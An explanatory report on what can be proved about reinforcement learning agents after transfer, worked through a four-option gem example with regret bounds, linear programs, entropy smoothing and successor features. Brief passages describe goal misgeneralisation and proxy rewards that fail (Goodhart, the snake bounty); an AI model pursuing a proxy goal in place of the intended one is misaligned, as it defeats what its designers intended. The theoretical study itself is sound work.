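# Provable guarantees for reinforcement learning agents when the reward changes

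## What a guarantee about a trained agent says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it numerical reward. A designer decides what earns reward (for example, a point for each object of a certain kind that the agent picks up), and a training algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever has earned more. People often want to use a trained agent in a setting whose rewards, dynamics or starting states differ from those of training. This is called transfer. For example, a warehouse robot that learned to fetch one kind of parcel may move to a site where it needs to fetch two kinds. This report covers what can be proved about an agent's behaviour after transfer, especially when the reward has changed.

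A guarantee about a trained agent is a theorem that rests on assumptions about the environment, what the agent can still learn or observe, and the size of the reward change. If those assumptions hold, the theorem bounds a measurable quantity, such as the number of blue gems the agent collects in an average episode or the reward it misses.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities (the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s), a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. So if an agent collects objects, the state has to include which objects remain. Otherwise the same move in the same place would sometimes yield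 a gem and sometimes nothing.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state, while other policies give each action a probability. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Both the environment and the policy can be random, so most theorems are about the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

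Many authors also discount rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This keeps the sum finite in environments that never end, but it also gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a gem that the agent picks up at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the return. A bound on the discounted return therefore constrains late gems much less than early ones, and it is not a bound on the number of gems. The example below has no discounting.

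### Four options and two kinds of gem

A very small environment is enough to work through the results numerically. In each episode, the agent chooses one of four options, each of which yields a fixed number of red and blue gems. During training, the reward is 1 per red gem and 0 per blue gem. After the transfer, it is 1 per gem of either colour.

| Option | Red gems | Blue gems | Return in training | Return after the change |
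|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Blue | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for each kind of object is its reward weight, so the weights change from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A policy here is four probabilities, one per option. Its expected counts are the average numbers of red and blue gems the agent picks up per episode. If a policy takes the red option half the time and the mixed option half the time, its expected counts are 3.5 red and 1.5 blue. Its return is 3.5 under the training weights and 5 under the new ones.

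On a graph with red gems on the horizontal axis and blue gems on the vertical axis, the four options are the points (4, 0), (0, 4), (3, 3) and (0, 0). By mixing options, a policy can reach any point in the four-sided figure with these corners. This figure is the achievable set, which contains every combination of expected counts that some policy can produce. It looks like a square with sides of length 4 whose top right corner has moved from (4, 4) to (3, 3). No policy can reach (4, 4), because it lies outside the set. The point (2, 2) lies inside, and a policy can reach it by tossing a coin to choose between (4, 0) and (0, 4).

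Changing the weights changes which point is best but leaves the figure the same. With the training weights, the best point is (4, 0), the furthest to the right. With the new weights, it is (3, 3), the furthest along the diagonal.

### From visits to counts

In the gem example the counts follow at once from four probabilities. In a larger environment the occupancy measure plays the same part. It records, for every pair of a state and an action, how often a policy visits that state and takes that action, on average over an episode. (In the discounted version a visit at step t counts as γ^t.) Write d(s, a) for that number, and c(s, a) for the average number of blue gems that action a yields in state s. Then

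expected blue count = sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × c(s, a).

Each visit contributes its gems, and d gives the average number of visits. The numbers c belong to the environment and are the same for every policy, so the expected count is a linear function of the occupancy measure. If one occupancy measure is the average of two others, its blue count is the average of their blue counts. The return is linear as well:

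expected return = red weight × expected red count + blue weight × expected blue count.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post introducing a 2024 conference paper on why optimising an imperfect measure can backfire, describes the geometry of the occupancy measures of all policies. With finitely many states and actions, they form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, whose corners belong to deterministic policies. Finding the best policy for a given reward means going as far as possible through the solid in the direction of that reward, which is a linear programming problem. The achievable set of gem counts is a kind of shadow of this solid, so it also has straight sides, and for any weights at least one of its best points is a corner.

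A commenter under the post objected that real state spaces are essentially infinite, and that any practical reward is a function of some compressed description of the states. The link between visits and counts still holds, because it is only arithmetic. But calculating the occupancy measure takes a lot of computation, as the post acknowledges, and for a large environment nobody could write out the full table.

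An expected count is also only an average, so a guarantee about the worst episode requires a different theorem. For example, a policy that takes the red option half the time and the empty option half the time has an expected count of 2 red gems but never picks up exactly 2.

### Regret

A policy's regret is how far its expected return falls below the best possible expected return under the same reward. The policy that always takes the red option has zero regret in training. Under the new weights it earns 4 where 6 was possible, so its regret is 2. A policy is ε-optimal if its regret is at most ε, so this one is 2-optimal for the new reward. A few results instead compare a policy with a base policy, which is a trusted policy that training keeps it close to.

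The size of a regret depends on the units of the reward. Changing the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 2) would double the red policy's regret to 4 without changing its behaviour. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) removes the units by defining normalised regret as 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's chance of success at a task and V* is the best achievable chance. The same formula applied to gem returns gives 1 − 4/6, or one third, under either set of weights. Readers need to know which definition of regret is in use to interpret a bound such as "at most 0.1".

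Low regret alone does not determine what the agent collects. Under the new weights, the red and blue policies both have a regret of 2 but opposite counts. Inferring the counts from the regret also requires knowing the shape of the achievable set.

If a policy's regret under the training weights is at most 0.5, it picks up at least 3.5 red gems on average. No policy can get past the edge from (4, 0) to (3, 3), where three times the red count plus the blue count equals 12, so the blue count is at most 12 − 10.5 = 1.5. This gives a small guarantee. If the environment stays the same, a policy that no longer learns and came within 0.5 of the best training return will pick up at most 1.5 blue gems per episode on average. Its return under the new weights will be between 3.5 and 5, while the best possible return is 6. Even a perfectly trained policy would get only 4.

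### What can change

Transfer can change the reward, the dynamics or the starting state, and a theorem about one kind of change may not hold for another. Nayebi's formal set-up defines the environment as states, actions, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states, and defines the goals separately.

Changing only the reward changes which point in the achievable set is best, but not the set itself. Changing the dynamics can change the set. For example, if someone removes two red gems from the red option, a policy that keeps choosing that option collects 2 instead of 4. Changing the starting state can put the agent in situations that did not occur in training, where its action probabilities are a side effect of training on other situations.

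If an agent neither learns nor sees the reward, its gem counts are trivial to predict when only the reward changes. The red policy picked up 4 red gems and no blue ones before the change, and it will do exactly the same afterwards, though the value of those counts will be different. Changing the reward weights alone doesn't put the agent in new situations, so hard questions about it arise when the layout or the starting state changes too. One example is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in situations it did not meet in training. A proxy goal is one that earns high reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

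### Three kinds of agent

People use the words "trained agent" for systems that respond to a new reward in very different ways.

A retrained or replanning agent receives the new reward and optimises it, either by learning further or by computing a plan from a model of the environment. In the gem example, it switches to the mixed option and earns 6. Theorems about such agents bound how far their return can fall below the best possible when their model is imperfect or their learning is limited.

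A recombining agent also receives the new reward, but it builds its behaviour from policies it learned for earlier ones. Suppose it has the red policy and the blue policy from separate training runs. If it can only pick one of them, it earns 4 whichever it picks, even if it chooses at random. If it has also recorded what the options it did not take would yield, it can work out that the mixed option is now worth 6 and take it. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on what the agent stored.

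A frozen policy no longer learns and does not see the new reward. It keeps taking the red option, for a return of 4.

Confusion between these agents usually comes from the shorthand that a reinforcement learning agent "maximises reward". *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects this shorthand, arguing that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it and that the resulting agent need not value reward at all. That is open to dispute as a general claim about deep learning. But a frozen policy that cannot observe the new reward does not, by definition, optimise it, because nothing connects that reward to the policy's choices. A theorem about agents that optimise the new reward therefore does not apply to such a policy.

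Even if we model the frozen policy as optimising some fixed weights of its own, we can't identify those weights from its training behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. In the gem example, the red option beats the mixed one whenever the red weight is more than three times the blue weight, so agents with (red, blue) weights of (1, 0) and (1, 0.3) both take the red option every time. But they would choose differently between two red gems and a pile of one red and four blue. The first agent scores these at 2 and 1 and takes the two red gems, while the second scores them at 2 and 2.2 and takes the other pile. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a related object, the "training-compatible goal set", which contains the goals consistent with the rewards in the training data.

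### Where the question came from

Research on the wider question of what training selects for has its own programme, which began with John Wentworth's post *Selection Theorems* (2021). Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He uses the term "selection theorem" for a result about which kinds of agent a selection process, such as natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit, will produce across a broad class of environments. He describes a kind of agent by its type signature, which specifies what sort of object represents the agent's goals and its model of the world, what the inputs and outputs of these parts are, and how they relate to the underlying physical system.

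The follow-up *Some Existing Selection Theorems* gives older results that fit the description. One is the Kelly criterion, from betting theory. Among bettors who make a sequence of independent bets and can stake up to their whole wealth each time, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve the highest long-run growth with probability 1. The result identifies which bettors one should expect to find after the market has run for a long time, but gives no reason why anyone ought to bet that way. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth similarly described the general hope as finding properties shared by systems that emerge from selection, mainly evolved organisms and neural networks.

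Neither the 2021 post nor the discussion beneath it calls for theorems about how many objects a trained agent will pick up. Wentworth comes closest in a reply to the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, suggesting that selection theorems could characterise when unintended agents arise inside a trained system and what goals they are likely to have. The wish list that followed days later, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), doesn't mention counts either. It is mostly about internal structure, such as whether evolved agents have separate modules for goals and for world models. It does predict that key results will come from "robust" optima, which are designs that still perform well after a small but permanent change in the environment. Robustness of this kind is a transfer property. A theorem about gem counts would answer a narrow, behavioural version of the same question, with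 the advantage that anyone could check it by counting.

A reviewer of the original post, writing as DragonGod, expected "no fundamental difficulty" in obtaining positive guarantees of safety properties. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, noted a couple of years later that little research had followed and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field as it stood. Nayebi has since proved quantitative selection theorems about the internal world models an agent must have if its average regret is low. No theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test, which matters whenever the reward changes. For example, if training gives no reward for blue gems, it does not test whether the agent can tell a blue gem from bare floor.

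## Proofs for agents that optimise the new reward

Guarantees are easiest to prove for retrained and replanning agents, because these agents optimise the new reward. Optimality is a strong assumption, and two lines of algebra are enough to derive from it a limit on how the agent's counts can change.

### The count inequality

Let w be the old reward weights and n the expected counts of a policy that is optimal under them. Let w′ be the new weights and n′ the expected counts of a policy that is optimal under those. The expected return, each weight times its count added up, is written w·n. The environment is the same before and after, so both policies were possible both times. Each must therefore do at least as well as the other under its own weights:

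w·n ≥ w·n′

w′·n′ ≥ w′·n

Adding the two lines and collecting terms gives

(w′ − w)·(n′ − n) ≥ 0.

Suppose the weight of blue gems rises by δ and no other weight changes. The terms for all other objects drop out, leaving δ × (change in the blue count) ≥ 0, so an optimal agent picks up at least as many blue gems on average as before. In the gem example, the weights go from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the best counts from (4, 0) to (3, 3), so the blue count rises by 3. The red count falls from 4 to 3, although the weight of red gems stays the same. The inequality doesn't limit that fall, because it multiplies the change in the red count by zero.

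The proof doesn't use the Markov property or the shape of the achievable set, and it holds for any optimal policy if several tie. It does assume that the counts are the ones the agent optimises. If the agent discounts later rewards, the inequality applies to discounted counts, and the actual number of gems collected can fall when their value rises. Suppose one plan yields a red gem at once and five blue gems at step 100, and another yields two blue gems at once. With a discount factor of 0.99, the five late gems count as only 1.83. The agent prefers the first plan when blue gems are worthless and the second when they are worth 6 each, so raising their value cuts the number it collects from five to two.

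Real agents are rarely exactly optimal. If the old policy has a regret of at most ε and the new one a regret of at most ε′, each of the two starting lines can fail by that much, and the sum becomes

(w′ − w)·(n′ − n) ≥ −(ε + ε′).

When one weight rises by δ, the count of that object can then fall by at most (ε + ε′)/δ. If the blue weight rises by 1 and both regrets are at most 0.5, the agent collects at most one blue gem fewer than before. If the weight rises by 0.1 instead, the bound is 10, which rules nothing out in an environment where no agent can collect more than 4.

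The formula gives the tightest possible limit without further assumptions, because the gem example can reach that limit exactly. Under weights (1, 1/3), the red and mixed options both return 4, so an agent that takes the mixed option and collects 3 blue gems has no regret. If the blue weight then rises by 0.1, the mixed option returns 4.3 and the red option still returns 4, so an agent that switches to the red option has a regret of 0.3. The formula limits the fall in blue gems to 0.3/0.1 = 3, and the agent's blue count falls from 3 to 0.

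Regret often comes from errors in the agent's estimate of the new reward. John Wentworth, commenting under *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that if an estimate is always within η of the true value, the regret from optimising it is at most 2η, because the agent can overrate its own choice by η and underrate the best one by η. Another commenter gave the version for discounted rewards, in which the regret is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in any state, and called it "horrible". With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 200. Wentworth objected that proxies usually fail because in some situations they are not close to the true value at all. The standard example is the British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. The bound applies only to estimates that are accurate in every situation the agent could reach.

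### The law of supply

The count inequality is the reinforcement learning version of the law of supply, which economists have used for decades to study firms. The law holds that a firm's output of a good never falls when the price of that good rises. Prices correspond to reward weights, quantities produced to counts, and profit to the return. *Stochastic Production and the Law of Supply* (Dasgupta, 1999) traces the history. Paul Samuelson showed in 1947 that the law follows from a condition on firms that maximise profit: a firm must earn at least as much from what it chose as it would have earned, at the same prices, from anything it chose on another occasion. Hal Varian later named this condition the Weak Axiom of Profit Maximization.

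The economic version also lets someone with no map of the environment make forecasts. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to forecast a firm's behaviour in new situations from data on its past choices. In the gem example, suppose an observer knows only that an optimal agent collected (4, 0) under weights (1, 0) and (3, 3) under weights (1, 1), and wants to predict its counts under (1, 2). The new collection must be worth at least 9 under (1, 2), since the agent could collect (3, 3) again for 9. It also can't be worth more than 6 under (1, 1), or the agent would have chosen it earlier. Subtracting the second condition from the first shows that the blue count is at least 3. The red count can't be negative, so the blue count is also at most 6. The true blue count is 3. The observer can't narrow the range further, because any behaviour that satisfies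 the axiom fits some possible set of options.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, also proposed an analogue of regret. Varian argued that exact optimisation "isn't a very interesting hypothesis" and that economists should measure how much more profit, in per cent, a firm would have made with a choice it made at another time. If an agent collects (2, 1) under weights (1, 1), it earns 3, while its old counts of (4, 0) would have earned 4. It gave up a third of its actual return, and its regret is at least 1. Observers can calculate this minimum without knowing the best possible return, but they can't calculate a maximum in the same way. Varian added that if a firm would repeatedly have done better with choices it made only later, those choices may not have been possible at the time. For an agent, this pattern would suggest that the environment had changed along with the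 reward.

When an agent's behaviour is random, the law of supply only constrains averages, but Dasgupta proved a version for the whole distribution. It assumes that when a price change makes a firm less likely to choose from some set of outputs, the lost probability goes to outputs at least as profitable, at the new prices, as the best in that set. Then, for any amount of a good, raising its price can't make the firm less likely to produce at least that much. For an agent, this would rule out the average blue count rising while episodes with no blue gems become more common. Low regret doesn't imply Dasgupta's condition, so someone would have to establish it separately.

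### Limits on a count from a linear program

Someone who does know the environment can get upper and lower limits on every count by linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the entries d(s, a) of the occupancy measure. None can be negative, and visits have to balance. The number of visits to a state s′ equals the chance of starting there plus all the arrivals from other visits:

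sum over a of d(s′, a) = start(s′) + sum over s and a of d(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a).

If episodes have a fixed length, there is one such equation for each state and time step. Every solution corresponds to at least one policy. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that dividing each d(s, a) by the total for that state recovers such a policy. In states the policy never visits, any action is consistent with the solution.

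Regret carries over without loss. For finite episodes, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) includes a proof that a policy is within ε of the best return exactly when its occupancy measure is within ε of the best solution to the linear program. This leads to a procedure for finding the limits:

1. Solve the program for the new weights to find the best possible return V*.
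2. Add the constraint that the return is at least V* − ε.
3. Under that constraint, maximise the expected count of the object in question, and then minimise it.

Every ε-optimal policy has a count between the two results, and some policy attains each of them.

In the gem example with weights (1, 1), V* is 6, so the added constraint on return is red + blue ≥ 6 − ε. The two edges that meet at (3, 3) give the other constraints needed, 3 × red + blue ≤ 12 and red + 3 × blue ≤ 12. Subtracting the return constraint from the first gives 2 × red ≤ 6 + ε, so the agent takes at most 3 + 0.5ε red gems. Subtracting the second from three times the return constraint gives 2 × red ≥ 6 − 3ε, so the agent takes at least 3 − 1.5ε red gems. Both limits hold for ε up to 2.

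| Regret ε | Fewest red gems | Most red gems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |

An agent that earns two thirds of the best return could therefore have any red count possible in the environment. Here the limits widen in proportion to the regret, at a rate that depends on how sharp the corner is.

The policies at the ends of these intervals usually have to randomise. With ε = 0.5, the agent with the most red gems takes the mixed option three quarters of the time and the red option otherwise. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that the best policy may also be random when a designer adds limits on expected costs to a decision problem. The usual method of working backwards from the last step no longer finds this policy, but linear programming does.

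*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a counting argument to show how much randomness a policy needs when an agent runs forever and minimises its average cost per step. In a problem with 50 states, the occupancy measure must satisfy 50 independent equations, so at most 50 of its entries can be non-zero at a corner. If the policy visits all 50 states, it uses exactly one action in each and is therefore deterministic. Each further constraint allows one more non-zero entry, so a single limit on regret requires a random choice in at most one state.

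Researchers in formal verification, who prove that systems meet a specification, have answered questions of this kind since the 2000s. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses linear programs to decide whether any policy can reach several sets of target states with given probabilities. It also shows how to approximate the frontier of possible trade-offs in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) covers objectives that include total rewards, such as gem counts. These methods look for one policy that meets a target, whereas a guarantee has to hold for all near-optimal policies. They can still check a guarantee by searching for a policy that violates it, because every ε-optimal agent takes at least two red gems exactly when no ε-optimal policy takes fewer than two.

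The main obstacle is the size of the program. With one state for every combination of position and remaining gems, a 10-by-10 grid with 20 gems has about 100 × 2^20, or 105 million, states. The program needs an unknown for every action in every state, and a separate set of these unknowns for each time step if episodes have a fixed length.

### Jumps at ties

The count inequality gives the direction in which a count moves but not how far it moves. With weights (1, b), the red option returns 4 and the mixed option returns 3 + 3b. The best blue count is 0 while b is below 1/3, jumps to 3 as b passes 1/3, and stays there until b reaches 3, above which the blue option is best and the count is 4. A designer who raises the blue weight from 0.33 to 0.34 therefore gets three extra blue gems per episode, but gets no more by raising it further to 2.9.

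Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proved that such jumps are general. Xu assumes discounted rewards and compact state and action spaces, which any finite environment satisfies. If the reward for every state and action changes by at most η, the optimal value of each action changes by at most η/(1 − γ), but the optimal policy can still jump. Suppose that two or more actions tie for best in some state, and a rule picks one of them. Xu raises the value of a different tied action by a tiny amount ε and works backwards to a reward function that would produce those values. This reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), but the other action is now the only best one, so the policy in that state switches entirely to that action.

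Choosing uniformly at random among tied actions doesn't stop the policy from changing abruptly. If m actions tie, a tiny change in the reward that favours one of them moves (m − 1)/m of the probability to that action, which is half for two actions and nine tenths for ten. Xu proved that the policy changes continuously if the best action is unique for every reward near the current one. With finitely many actions, the policy therefore doesn't change at all until the reward reaches a tie.

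The jump has almost no effect on the return, so low regret gives little control over counts near a tie. At b = 0.34 the mixed option returns 4.02, and an agent that keeps taking the red option has a regret of only 0.02. For b between 1/3 and 3, the blue count of an ε-optimal agent can be as much as 3ε/(3b − 1) below the best policy's count of 3. This is 1.5ε at b = 1 and 150ε at b = 0.34. Designers who want predictable counts therefore need to know roughly where the ties are and keep the new weights well away from them.

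### Smoothing with an entropy bonus

One remedy is to reward the agent for acting randomly. Many training algorithms add an entropy bonus, which is a temperature α times the entropy of the policy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices) in each state visited. With one choice per episode, the best policy takes each option with a probability proportional to exp(return/α), so options with similar returns get similar probabilities. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the entropy term is strongly curved as a function of the occupancy measure, which helps to explain the smoothing in larger environments. The return alone is linear in the occupancy measure, so a whole edge of solutions can be equally good. Adding the curved term leaves a single best point, which moves gradually along the edge as the weights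 change.

At a temperature of 0.5, the gem agent's expected blue count changes gradually:

| Blue weight b | Blue count without the bonus | Blue count with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.36 |
| 1/3 | anything from 0 to 3 | 1.51 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.96 |

Xu proved a limit on how fast such a policy can change. If no reward changes by more than η, the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state (the share of probability that moves) is at most η/(2α(1 − γ)). When b goes from 0.3 to 0.4, the return of the blue option changes by 0.4 and the others by less, so η is 0.4. The gem agent makes one choice, so γ is 0 and the bound is 0.4/(2 × 0.5) = 0.4. The actual shift is 0.15. The bound soon becomes useless as tasks get longer. With α still at 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 in the rewards already raises the bound to 1,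 which any two policies satisfy.

The bonus also lowers the agent's return somewhat. The gem agent has a regret of 0.12 under the training weights and 0.07 under the new ones. Xu warns that the policy becomes less decisive and gives some probability to nearly optimal actions that a flawed reward fails to penalise properly. Lowering the temperature reduces these problems but brings back the jump.

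The count inequality still holds exactly despite this regret. Suppose the agent maximises w·n plus an extra term that depends only on its policy and is the same before and after the change. When we add the two optimality conditions, the extra terms cancel, leaving (w′ − w)·(n′ − n) ≥ 0. An agent with an entropy bonus therefore never picks up fewer blue gems on average when their weight rises, even though it isn't optimal for either set of weights. The same is true of an agent with a fixed penalty for straying from a base policy, or a fixed penalty on long routes that its designers don't know about.

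In the gem example, the conclusion of Dasgupta's theorem also holds for the agent with the bonus. Raising the blue weight multiplies the odds of each option by a factor that grows with its number of blue gems, so the chance of collecting at least any given number of blue gems can't fall.

### The least reward that guarantees a goal

Sometimes the designer wants to know how large a reward must be to make the agent do something. In *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, An, Ding and Du (2024) studied an agent that must reach a goal state within J steps. The agent uses a learned model of the environment to search for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward, takes the first action and then plans again. They assume that the environment is deterministic, the model predicts rewards correctly and no reward is negative.

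The agent is then certain to reach the goal only if the goal is reachable in J steps and some path through it earns more than every path that avoids it. If the best path through the goal only ties with one that avoids it, the agent may take the latter, so the probability of reaching the goal is below 1. For example, if the agent can earn 1 per step for five steps by avoiding the goal, and nothing on the way to it, then without discounting the goal must be worth more than 5 to guarantee that the agent reaches it.

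An and colleagues also give a condition they describe as sufficient. The goal's reward, discounted as if the agent arrived at the last permitted step, must exceed the total reward of every path that avoids the goal. They propose this to replace the practice of giving the goal an arbitrary large reward such as 9999, which can fail if another state has a similarly large reward.

However, the proof compares complete plans, while the agent replans after every step. Suppose the agent always plans five steps ahead. The goal is one step away, is worth 10 and ends the episode, and the agent earns 1 for each step it waits. Paths that avoid the goal earn at most 5, so the condition holds. But the best plan is to wait four times and then enter the goal, for a total of 14. After waiting once, the agent makes a new five-step plan that also begins with waiting, so it never reaches the goal. Without discounting,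 no goal reward is large enough to prevent this, because waiting first always adds to the total. The proof does hold for an agent that carries out its first plan, or that shortens its plans as the deadline approaches.

When several goals are ranked by preference, the paper requires each goal to be worth more than J times any less preferred one. With a limit of J = 10 steps and four goals, the top goal must be worth more than 1,000 times the bottom one. This rule can fail when the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9, a lesser goal pays 1 for every step the agent stays there, and a better goal pays 11 but takes all ten steps to reach. After discounting, staying at the lesser goal for ten steps is worth 5.9 and reaching the better goal is worth only 3.8. The planner therefore chooses the lesser goal, even though 11 is more than ten times 1.

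### When the dynamics change too

All the bounds on counts so far assume that the achievable set stays the same. When the dynamics change, the standard tool is the simulation lemma, which limits how much a policy's performance can differ between two similar environments. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in work on efficient exploration. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the best possible version.

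Suppose that the two environments start in the same state and that, for every state and policy, their next-state probabilities differ by a share of at most p. The lemma holds for any reward between 0 and 1 per step, so we can choose a reward of 1 for each blue gem. If the agent picks up at most one blue gem per step, the lemma bounds the difference between its expected blue gem counts in the two environments. For episodes of H steps, the older version of the bound is p × H(H − 1)/2, which is 12.25 gems for 50 steps and p = 0.01.

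Lobel and Parr noticed that this calculation counts some errors more than once. In effect, it lets the two environments drift apart by a fresh 1% at every step, until more than 100% of the probability has moved. They tracked the overlap between the two distributions instead. At least 1 − p of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − p)^t remains after t steps. In the worst case, the policy collects a gem at every step in the part that one environment doesn't share with the other, and nothing in the corresponding part of the other. Adding up over the episode gives

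difference in count ≤ H − (1 − (1 − p)^H)/p,

which is 10.5 gems for the same numbers. With discounting the improvement is much larger. For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the old bound is 99 out of a possible 100, and the new one is 49.75. A two-state example reaches the discounted bound exactly. In one environment a state pays 1 forever, while in the other the agent slips with probability p per step into a state that pays nothing.

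The lemma compares the same policy in two environments. Lobel and Parr show that an agent that plans with an inaccurate model and then acts in the real environment has regret of at most twice the lemma's bound. As in Wentworth's argument about estimated rewards, the bound doubles because the model can overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one.

Combining the lemma with the count inequality covers a change in both reward and dynamics. Let B be the lemma's bound on the difference in any policy's return between the two environments. Each of the two optimality conditions now compares policies across environments, which costs a further B, so

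(w′ − w)·(n′ − n) ≥ −(ε + ε′ + 2B).

With 50 steps, at most one gem per step and p = 0.001, B is about 1.2. If blue gems go from worthless to worth 1 each, an agent that is optimal before and after the change loses at most 2.4 blue gems per episode.

Such a small p is hard to satisfy because it has to hold in every state. If moving one wall makes a step from some state always lead to a different square than before, p is 1 for that state. The bound then becomes H − 1, or 49 gems out of 50, even if the agent never goes near the wall. The lemma is much more useful for small errors spread over the whole environment, such as those in a learned model, than for a large change in one place.

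### What the proofs assume

| Result | Assumptions about the agent | Assumptions about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Count inequality | Regret of at most ε before the change and ε′ after it, or exact optimality with a fixed extra term | The same achievable set before and after |
| Limits from the linear program | Regret of at most ε under the new weights | Finitely many states and actions, with known dynamics and gem counts |
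| Xu's entropy bound | Exact maximisation of discounted return plus entropy bonus | Unchanged dynamics and finitely many actions |
| Goal guarantee | Correct reward predictions, a search over all plans, and no endless postponement through replanning | Deterministic dynamics, non-negative rewards and a goal within reach |
| Simulation lemma for counts | The same policy in both environments | The same starting state, similar dynamics in every state and at most one gem per step |

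The results about counts also assume that the return is the sum of weights times counts, which fails if a second blue gem is worth less than the first. A designer can still use the count inequality by treating "at least one blue gem" and "at least two blue gems" as separate objects with their own weights. The inequality then limits the probability of each. Raising the weight of "at least one blue gem" guarantees that the agent is no less likely to find one, but the total number of blue gems it finds could fall.

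These proofs also assume that the environment does not respond to the agent's policy. Chen and Huang study cases where it does, such as a recommender system whose users change their habits in response to its recommendations. Each policy then has its own dynamics and rewards, so the two optimality conditions no longer compare counts from the same achievable set. Repeated retraining can settle on a policy that is the best one for users with the habits it has produced, but worse than another policy that would produce different habits. Chen and Huang prove that if an entropy bonus outweighs the environment's sensitivity to the policy, and the agent visits every state often enough, any policy that no small adjustment can improve is also the best one overall under the objective that includes the bonus.

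The regret under the new reward, ε′, is usually the hardest number to obtain. In a small environment, the linear program gives V*, and comparing V* with the agent's measured return gives ε′. Agents that recombine earlier policies have their own regret bounds, which depend on those policies. For a large trained model, nobody can calculate V*, so experiments have to test whether the model is close to optimal on a new goal.

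## Proofs for agents that reuse earlier policies

An agent that recombines earlier policies evaluates each one under the new reward weights and uses the results to choose its actions. Several theorems bound its regret before it takes any steps in the new task.

### Storing counts instead of values

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Q(s, a) combines what will happen and how much reward it brings into a single number, so it goes out of date when the reward weights change.

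Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed storing the two parts separately. For each policy, the agent learns successor features ψ(s, a), which are the expected discounted totals of whatever features of the environment can earn reward. If the features are gems, ψ(s, a) contains a discounted red count and a discounted blue count, and

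Q(s, a) = red weight × ψ_red(s, a) + blue weight × ψ_blue(s, a).

When the weights change, the agent only has to redo this multiplication. Successor features extend Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts future visits to each state. An agent can learn successor features with any method that learns action values, because both obey the same kind of equation. For successor features, ψ(s, a) is the gems collected now plus γ times the successor features of the next state and the action the policy takes there.

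### Generalised policy improvement

The agent then combines its stored policies by a rule called generalised policy improvement. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, set out an algorithm that works roughly as follows:

1. For each training task, learn a policy and its successor features, and store them.
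2. In the new task, obtain the new weights. If nobody supplies them, estimate them by adjusting the weights whenever the predicted reward differs from the one received.
3. In the current state, multiply the successor features of every stored policy, for every action, by the new weights. Three policies and four actions give twelve values.
4. Take the action with the highest value, whichever policy it came from.
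5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 in the next state, where a different policy may supply the highest value.

The agent can also learn a new policy for the task along the way and add it to the store.

The 2016 paper proved that, if the stored values are exact, this agent does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. If the agent takes the highest-valued action once and then follows the policy that supplied the value, it earns at least as much as any stored policy would. Applying the rule again at each later step cannot lower the return. If the stored values are off by up to ε, the agent may do worse than the best stored policy, but by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

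In the gem example with weights (1, 1), an agent that has stored the red and blue policies takes the mixed option, even though neither policy would take it. The agent does this because the option's successor features are (3, 3) under both policies.

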